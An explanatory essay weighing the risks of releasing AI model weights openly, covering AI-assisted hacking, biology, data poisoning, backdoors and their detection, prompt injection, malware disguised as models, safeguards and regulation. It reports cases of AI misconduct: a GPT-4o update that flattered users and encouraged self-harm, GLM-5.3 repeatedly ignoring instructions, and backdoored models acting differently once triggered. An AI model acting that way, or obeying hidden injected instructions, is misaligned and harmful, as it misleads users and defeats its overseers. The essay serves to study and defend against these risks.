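On 6 October, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, giving defenders no head start. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of the existing trend rather than a sudden jump. His evidence was that no serious attacks were known to have used GLM-5.3, which had reached a similar level of ability. Lambert quotes a much more pessimistic prediction from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

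Later that month, researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites run on, and in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. Some experts called the wave of alarming news "Black October". According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an attacker could use the worst PHP flaw to take over the computer running any website that had not installed the fix. The PHP team had planned to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but word got out more than six hours early. Another security team, which knew only that news about PHP was coming, had independently found the same flaw within a night. Even a hint about where to look may be enough for skilled people with good tools to find a flaw.

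Mowshowitz reports that the people who found the PHP flaws used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, and disclosed the flaws so that others could repair them. This part of Black October was defensive work, even though it frightened people and left many websites exposed for a time.

Hackers have also used AI in real attacks. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers who mostly supervise while AI agents attack websites. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, attribute the month's trouble both to AI finding flaws and to AI helping hackers exploit them. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, thinks AI has given attackers an edge. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that criminals who spread ransomware,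 which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, used AI agents against an estimated 62 organisations, with a person approving the agents' steps.

AI-assisted attacks are strong evidence that AI helps criminals, but they count against open release only if the criminals used an open model and couldn't have got the same help from a closed one. Knowing only that an attack involved AI isn't enough to establish either condition.

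Criminals have taken an interest in open models. Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, told Axios that many of the AI-made attack tools in circulation were still not very good because few criminals knew how to use AI on a large scale. Defenders were also interested, and two security companies found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

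On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that the word undersells what is coming for anyone who wasn't expecting turbulence. He now expects companies to have to change how they maintain software, at considerable cost. He still thinks people confuse a flaw with a disaster. To use the Firefox attack, for instance, an attacker also has to get victims to visit the right page. He takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, though they could equally mean that it is close to its limits.

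The prediction is hard to judge. "Fine" could include a clear rise in attacks, so only a catastrophe would have plainly refuted it. The comparison with GLM-5.3 also has a serious weakness, because that model came out after the Glasswing partners had spent months finding and repairing flaws. If Mythos's weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had the model before those flaws were fixed. September may therefore have been quiet partly because of the caution that Lambert thought exaggerated. Moonshot's later release of the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder test of his claim.

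### Why biology may be different

A software company can copy a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, but there is no similar way to distribute a defence against a new biological virus. In the statement Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

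Giving attackers and defenders the same AI model may not leave them evenly matched, because a defence such as a vaccine takes time to test and deliver. Scientists designed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Trials then took most of the year, and manufacturing the doses and vaccinating people took much longer still. An AI model could speed up the design of a vaccine, which was already fast, but it can do less to shorten a trial in which doctors have to wait and see who falls ill.

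The attack might also be slow, since most beginners in the novice trial struggled with the laboratory work even with AI's help. A trained scientist would struggle less. Mark Zuckerberg proposes controls on materials and faster approval of treatments, which would narrow the gap that Amodei describes, but only if governments acted before an attack.

A successful attack could also do more harm in biology than in software. If criminals exploit a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla can repair it after the first victims come forward. But a contagious virus keeps spreading while people work on a defence, so one successful attack could outweigh many failed ones.

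Amodei presents the imbalance as a worry, not an established fact. The tests he wants before release can measure how much a model helps with dangerous biology, but his argument depends just as much on how quickly a country could vaccinate its people, which those tests can't measure.

### What favours each side

The speed of repair is probably the most important difference between these fields, and it varies a lot even within computing. A browser can update itself overnight, but Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices and industrial control systems often have to wait for scheduled maintenance or depend on a manufacturer to change their software. A hospital may therefore be unable to fix a scanner for months, even when it knows exactly what is wrong.

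Some harms don't depend on a flaw that defenders could fix. A bank can warn its customers about fraud and filter suspicious messages, but it can't remove people's tendency to trust a convincing letter. When someone makes a fake sexual image of a classmate, having an equally good image generator doesn't help the victim.

| What needs protecting | Main defence | Likely effect of giving everyone the same model |
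|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | Find flaws and send out repairs | Favours defenders if repairs reach users before attackers can study them |
| Equipment with a fixed maintenance schedule | The same, but months later | Favours attackers until the repair arrives |
| People targeted by fraud | Warnings, filters and checks on payments | Uncertain, since AI helps with filters as well as with deception |
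| People shown in fake sexual images | Removing images and prosecuting offenders | Favours attackers |
| A population exposed to a new virus | Vaccines, treatments and control of materials | Probably favours attackers |

Software defenders have other advantages. They can usually see their own source code and logs, which outsiders lack. Their work also accumulates, because each repaired flaw protects everyone who installs the update, including people who have never used AI. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important programs in languages that rule out whole classes of mistakes, so that attackers have fewer flaws to find. But such projects take years, and attackers can use a new model as soon as they download it. An open release could therefore cause more break-ins at first but leave software more secure in the end.

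A developer can't easily release an open model only for the fields where it favours defenders. A closed service can help a vetted team with software security and still block questions about pathogens, but the GLM-5.2 weights that helped Hugging Face read its logs also contain whatever the model learned about biological viruses.

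## Attacks on the models themselves and the value of outside inspection

Attackers also target AI models and the people who rely on them. They can corrupt a model's training text, hide instructions in documents it later processes, or disguise malware as a model. Publishing the weights makes some of these attacks easier, but it also lets outsiders look for damage that otherwise only the developer could find.

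### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, much of it from websites that anyone can create or edit. An attacker can put documents there that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase or situation (the trigger). Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

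Earlier research assumed that attackers would have to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. If the backdoor worked, the model wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

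A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough for models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number would be enough for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The team also didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant.

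In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

Whether a developer later publishes the weights makes little difference to this kind of attack, because developers of open and closed models both collect text from the web. But once the weights are public, anyone can download the model, add a backdoor and share the altered copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that open models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, which gives a single malicious person more chances to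 add something harmful. A business that downloads a modified version has to trust everyone who worked on it.

### Hidden instructions for AI agents

An attacker can hijack an AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a manager's messages might forward them to the attacker instead.

Models have become more resistant to such attacks, but attackers who could try ten times still succeeded about half the time, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*. It compared figures that developers had reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

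An open-weight model isn't necessarily easy to hijack. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an assistant in a simulated office with invented emails, appointments and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had a program search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the malicious instructions, so the ranking is tentative.

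The comparison also favored the closed models, because CAISI tested them with their outer safeguards on and tested the open models without any, as they would be if someone simply downloaded and ran them. A business running an open model could add its own filters, which might narrow the gap. The differences among the open models suggest that resistance to hijacking depends a lot on how the developer trained the model, not just on whether the weights are public.

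Publishing the weights helps both attackers and testers. An attacker with a copy can privately try thousands of hidden instructions before using one against a company that runs the same model. The operator of a closed model might notice so many attempts. With the weights, CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without relying on Z.ai's service or showing the company what it was testing. It didn't need the weights to measure resistance to hijacking, though, since it tested the closed models through their developers' services.

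Keeping weights private doesn't fully protect a closed model, because attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones. Defences can carry over too. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques first developed on open models.

### Malware disguised as a model

Some attackers only pretend to offer a model. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a public repository of files on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the attackers had copied the description of Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, almost word for word and added instructions to run a program included with the files. The program displayed fake training results while secretly downloading software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency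 wallets from Windows computers.

The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and all but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that looked automatically generated. Nobody knows how many real people ran the program. HiddenLayer also found that another account had six repositories containing a nearly identical program. They were named like versions of popular open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and one was advertised as an "uncensored" model.

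Open distribution makes this trick easier, because people get used to downloading files from strangers and running them. Customers of a closed model don't have to download it, although thieves can steal their access keys. But the malicious part was an ordinary program, so the attack would have worked without any weights in the folder. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such malware from backdoors in the weights and recommends ordinary malware scanners as the first defence against it.

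Public scrutiny worked here much as it does for open-source software. HiddenLayer could examine the program, work out what it did and report it to Hugging Face, which removed the repository. The removal protected later visitors but couldn't help people who had already run the program. HiddenLayer advised them to wipe their computers and replace every password stored on them.

### What outsiders have learned from weights

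Access to weights has helped researchers study backdoors. In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors, and in 2022 it extended the work to removing them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, states that work on large language models became possible only when Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models in February 2023.

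In one TrojAI experiment, researchers planted backdoors in 40 language models and trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. The best detector for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Signs of a backdoor usually appeared by the fourth of the models' 32 layers, well before a model produced its answer. But the researchers trained the detectors on examples of each trigger, which someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

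*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that a team at Microsoft built to find unknown triggers. The team found that a model with a backdoor tends to memorise the text used to plant it, and may repeat parts of that text, including the trigger. The trigger also changes how the model distributes its attention across a request. The scanner uses these signs to list likely triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights and reports a low rate of false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

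Souly and colleagues needed more than the final weights for part of their study. The non-profit EleutherAI had published the code for its Pythia models and copies saved at many points during training, so the researchers could resume training one model from its halfway point and add poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German. This backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

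These findings are useful, but none led to a repair of existing copies of a public model, because the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves and there was nothing to recall. If someone found a real backdoor in a popular open model, the people running it would have to learn of the backdoor and then replace or retrain their copies. Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem, so replacing the model would be safer than trying to clean it.

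Casper and colleagues describe a repair that reached every user of a closed model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The testers didn't need the weights to find the problem. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, and users didn't have to install anything. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

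### Why a backdoor can survive inspection

A backdoor may consist of small changes spread across billions of weights, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Inspectors can't try every possible request to find the trigger. Reese and colleagues warn that it can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which is much harder to search for than a fixed phrase.

In the TrojAI programme, statistical checks of the weights worked best on small models, because the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out in large ones. Models without backdoors also caused false alarms, because they often learn mistaken shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look much like deliberate backdoors.

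An attacker may escape detection by planting a less reliable backdoor. Four of the TrojAI detection programs had perfect scores on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the researchers tried these programs on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. A backdoor that works only some of the time could still be useful to an attacker if many people use the model.

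Microsoft's method has limits too. The company says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the response varies, as it would if the trigger made the model write insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of whether a model will reveal its own trigger. The hidden behaviour appeared when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only this sampling step, not Microsoft's whole scanner.

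A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street suggests how hard it can be for outsiders to find a backdoor. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the entrant zxsimon, says that entrants received all the weights and a smaller model to practise on. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, tushard, relays the organisers' results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model and three fully solved the first large one, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

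Having the weights did help some entrants. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant made partial progress by analysing the weights after ordinary prompting had failed. All the entrants also knew that each model contained a backdoor, an advantage that a real inspector would lack.

Even knowing the hidden behaviour may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to the situation that sets it off, such as a user mentioning that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

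### Why training data can matter more

Poisoned documents are readable, unlike model weights. Someone with the training data can search it for strange repeated phrases or trace a suspicious answer back to the text that caused it. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers have to choose their documents first and defenders can then inspect the data and the finished model.

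For most models, only the developer can inspect both the training data and the weights. A closed model's customers can inspect neither, while users of a typical open-weight model can inspect only the weights. The TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because organisations that obtain a model from someone else often can't see its training data. That problem has become more common as the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data has fallen.

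The Stanford Internet Observatory could find links to child abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data because the dataset was public. Proving they were there from the model's weights would have been very hard. But the discovery didn't make the copies of the model already in circulation any safer.

Inspecting the training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. A few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find among many millions, especially if inspectors don't know what they look like. Souly and colleagues also cite research in which a model learned hidden responses to particular prompts even though those prompts never appeared in its training text, so filtering the text may not be enough.

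Someone could also add a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on private data after the main training, and a search of the published dataset wouldn't reveal it. To rule this out, an inspector would need the data from every stage of training and some way to confirm that it produced the published weights. The most direct way is to retrain the model, which few outsiders could afford for a leading model.

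## Measures that could make open release safer

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer ban users, monitor use or recall the model, but it can still decide what the model learns, find out what a malicious user could turn it into, and choose who gets the weights first. Governments can also regulate developers, companies that use or host open models, or individuals. The aim is to reduce misuse while keeping most of the benefits of openness.

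### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering is meant to stop a model from learning dangerous material, so that a user who removes the model's trained refusals gains little.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering training data to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A simple program first checked every training document against a list of specialist terms and let most documents through. A small language model then judged whether the documents containing several of the terms were about the dangerous subject. They report that the filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

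The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and others on all of it. The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, but did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training. Those safeguards usually fail within a few dozen steps.

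However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them later, for example through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped, but nothing the team tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing material. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, because someone who already has the right scientific papers could still ask the model to explain them.

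Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little to prevent toxic language or remove knowledge of very narrow topics. They also note that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Hacking knowledge is especially hard to filter out because models learn to attack software from much of the same material they use to learn to write and repair it. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three simulated networks.

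It isn't clear how well the method would work on the largest models. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses. A developer may not discover this failure until the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean starting again.

Users may also reject a filtered model. Stability AI removed most adult images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users complained and kept using version 1.5. The company loosened the filter in its next version about two weeks later. Filtering does less good if an unfiltered model of similar quality is already available.

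### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model so hard to alter that removing its safeguards takes nearly as much work as training a new model. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can at best make tampering take a lot of work.

The cost of removing a model's safeguards would deter many individuals, but Tse and colleagues point out that people without the skill to alter a model can download a copy that someone else has altered. The cost therefore has to deter the most capable people who might share an altered copy, which is much harder than deterring an ordinary user.

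Current safeguards for open models are far from robust. According to Tse and colleagues, a short period of further training often removes trained refusals and undoes attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Such attempts, known as unlearning, tend to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, and in some experiments they failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Weak tests have also led reviewers to overestimate how long safeguards last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this research promising but says developers have found robust protection hard to achieve.

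Another idea is to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only after an authorised system unlocks it. Nobody has shown that this works for the most capable models. It would also remove part of what people value in open models, because whoever held the keys could refuse to unlock a copy, much as the developer of a closed model can suspend a user's account.

### Modules that a developer can hold back

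In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei names research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI safety, as one promising approach to safer open models. In modular training, the developer steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a separate group of weights. The developer can then publish the model without those weights and give the complete version only to people it has vetted.

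An earlier study involving Anthropic researchers, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), shows how the separation can work. The researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia and reserved some of its weights for biology. Training on text labelled as biology changed only those weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Teaching the model biology again took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common unlearning method.

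Modular training also handled labeling mistakes better than filtering did. If a filter misses a document about viruses, the model learns from it normally. With modular training, some of what the model learns from that document still ends up in the reserved weights, so the developer removes it with the rest.

Modular training would suit a developer like Z.ai, which wants defenders to have the strongest hacking abilities but worries about giving them to everyone. The developer would need only one expensive training run to produce both versions. But Tse and colleagues say researchers have so far demonstrated this separation only at small scale. Hacking may also be too closely tied to ordinary programming to separate cleanly, and a user could still supply the missing information, as they can with a filtered model.

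### Testing a model at its most dangerous

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. Its researchers then trained the model as a rich and skilled attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained one copy, with access to the web, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. This is a much better guide to the risk of an open release than testing only the version that refuses harmful requests, since anyone can alter the weights once they are released.

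Even the altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own standards without external oversight. Three outside groups of experts reviewed OpenAI's method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations, but the groups had no power to stop the release. Özcan and colleagues also criticize the comparison for depending on which other models exist at the time. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

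People soon made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. OpenAI's researchers had assumed this would happen and had measured what the model could do without refusals, so these versions don't show that the test failed. A more serious weakness of the test is that its result can become outdated if somebody later finds a better way to train the model or connects it to more powerful tools.

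Tse and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin by treating a given ability as more dangerous in an open model than in a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can also rely on monitoring and account bans. They sort models into three zones. A developer could publish a model in the green zone, even allowing for the altered versions people are likely to make. It would release a yellow model in stages or only to some users, and hold back a red model until it had reduced the risk. Tse and colleagues set no numerical limits for open models, so a developer would still have a lot of discretion in choosing a zone.

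### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for further safety work. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release (Baptista and Chen, 2026). According to the model card, the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected in the later stages of training.

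Besides giving security partners early access, Z.ai announced three protections: a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Z.ai planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, but it can enforce that only on its own service. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after publication.

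The company published the weights on 28 August, as planned. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, Z.ai's Li Zixuan said that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. Other accounts say it is the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition. Under either version, an individual or a small company can run and alter the model without asking anyone.

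By early September, Hugging Face had recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3. The model card lists scores on many tests of ability but omits what the two weeks of safety work found or changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the published model safer. Anthropic's researchers easily got past the model's safeguards, and the security company Irregular found that it could complete three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

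The delay did give some defenders a head start. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects. A longer delay would have given those projects more time to fix flaws. It would also have reduced Z.ai's lead over other open developers, which might have released an equally capable model in the meantime.

### Access for vetted researchers

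A developer can also give outsiders deeper access to a model without publishing it. Researchers might inspect its internal activity and fine-tune it on the developer's machines without receiving a copy. That would be enough for much of the safety research that people now do with open weights. Tse and colleagues list this kind of access among the options for models in the yellow zone, along with downloads for approved users only. Özcan and colleagues expect that developers may one day have to reserve the weights of some advanced models for verified users and approved purposes.

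Developers can limit downloads to approved applicants, but a single recipient can undo that restriction by sharing the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum, where anyone could copy them.

Giving people access only on the developer's machines avoids that danger but loses some benefits of open release. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company still couldn't use the model, and a business would still depend on its supplier. Independent researchers without a university or a well-known employer might struggle to get approval. A developer might also turn away its sharpest critics, so outside scrutiny would be more credible if an independent body chose who got access.

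### Rules about openness, capability and conduct

Legislators can regulate models according to how developers release them, how capable they are, or what people do with them. The European Union's AI Act combines the first two approaches. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. The Act exempts developers from these duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

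The exemption doesn't cover every openly released model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licence restricts commercial use, so Meta's Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify. The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computing, based on their abilities. Developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

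The EU requires less paperwork from most developers of open models but applies the same rules to the most dangerous models, whether open or closed. This fits the evidence better than a rule that treats all open models as dangerous or all of them as safe. But the rules protect less against misuse of open models, because only the developer of a closed model can restrict it after release.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a review of AI models with widely available weights. The resulting report, published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in July 2024, advised against immediate restrictions and proposed a system for deciding when to impose them. The government would collect evidence about open models, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to some weights. President Trump revoked Biden's order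 in January 2025. The report's advice reflected the weaker open models of its time, so it isn't strong evidence about whether the government should restrict a model like GLM-5.3.

By November 2026, the debate in Congress was more about where open models came from. The Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes the chairs' recommendations to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models as an alternative.

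Such a rule could protect an agency from a model with a hidden backdoor, or from depending on a foreign supplier. Like the broader ban that Amodei opposes, it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because most criminals are not federal contractors and the rule would not apply to them. More American open models would also give criminals more to choose from, unless those models were harder to misuse.

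Three major proposals before Congress in December 2026, including Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, focus on models' capabilities. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models harmed third parties through actions the developers didn't intend.

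Approval before release matters most for open models, because it is the last point at which a government can stop the weights from spreading. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might matter less for misuse. It concerns unintended model behavior, so it may not cover a person who deliberately uses a downloaded copy to attack someone. All three measures would affect American developers more than Chinese ones. The United States could stop Meta from publishing a model, but it couldn't easily stop Moonshot from doing so in China or prevent Americans from downloading the files.

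A fourth, stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced it in September. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that it would criminalise some AI that people already use.

### A person running a downloaded model at home

These rules mostly apply to organisations. Someone who has already downloaded GLM-5.3 and runs it privately would notice few of them:

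| Rule | Whom it mainly binds | Effect on a person at home |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers, and organisations that use AI | Very little for private use |
| House chairs' proposals | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | None |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Developers of advanced models | Could keep future models from them, but not remove copies they have |
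| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Mainly developers | Might apply if their model had the listed traits |
| Laws against fraud, hacking and biological weapons | Everyone | Apply in full, if police can identify them |
| British law on models designed for child abuse images | Anyone who adapts or distributes one | Applies, but only to models of that kind |

The AI Act generally puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A career fraudster might not qualify for this exemption, but fraud is already a crime. A person who fine-tunes a model can in principle take on a developer's duties, but the Commission's guidelines say it expects this only when the fine-tuning uses at least a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals.

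Of these measures, only laws about conduct clearly reach someone who misuses a model privately. They apply whether or not the model is open, wherever it came from and however capable it is, and they don't restrict researchers and hospitals. However, police usually act after a crime, and they get little earlier warning when the model runs privately. That may be acceptable for most fraud, since the courts can punish the offender and sometimes recover the money, but it is a poor way to deal with an engineered virus.

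Governments can partly make up for this by controlling other things that a criminal needs. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and better security for power grids and nuclear plants. A company that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one without knowing whether the customer used an open model, a closed model or none. Such checks would also address misuse of models that people have already downloaded, which no rule about future releases can do.
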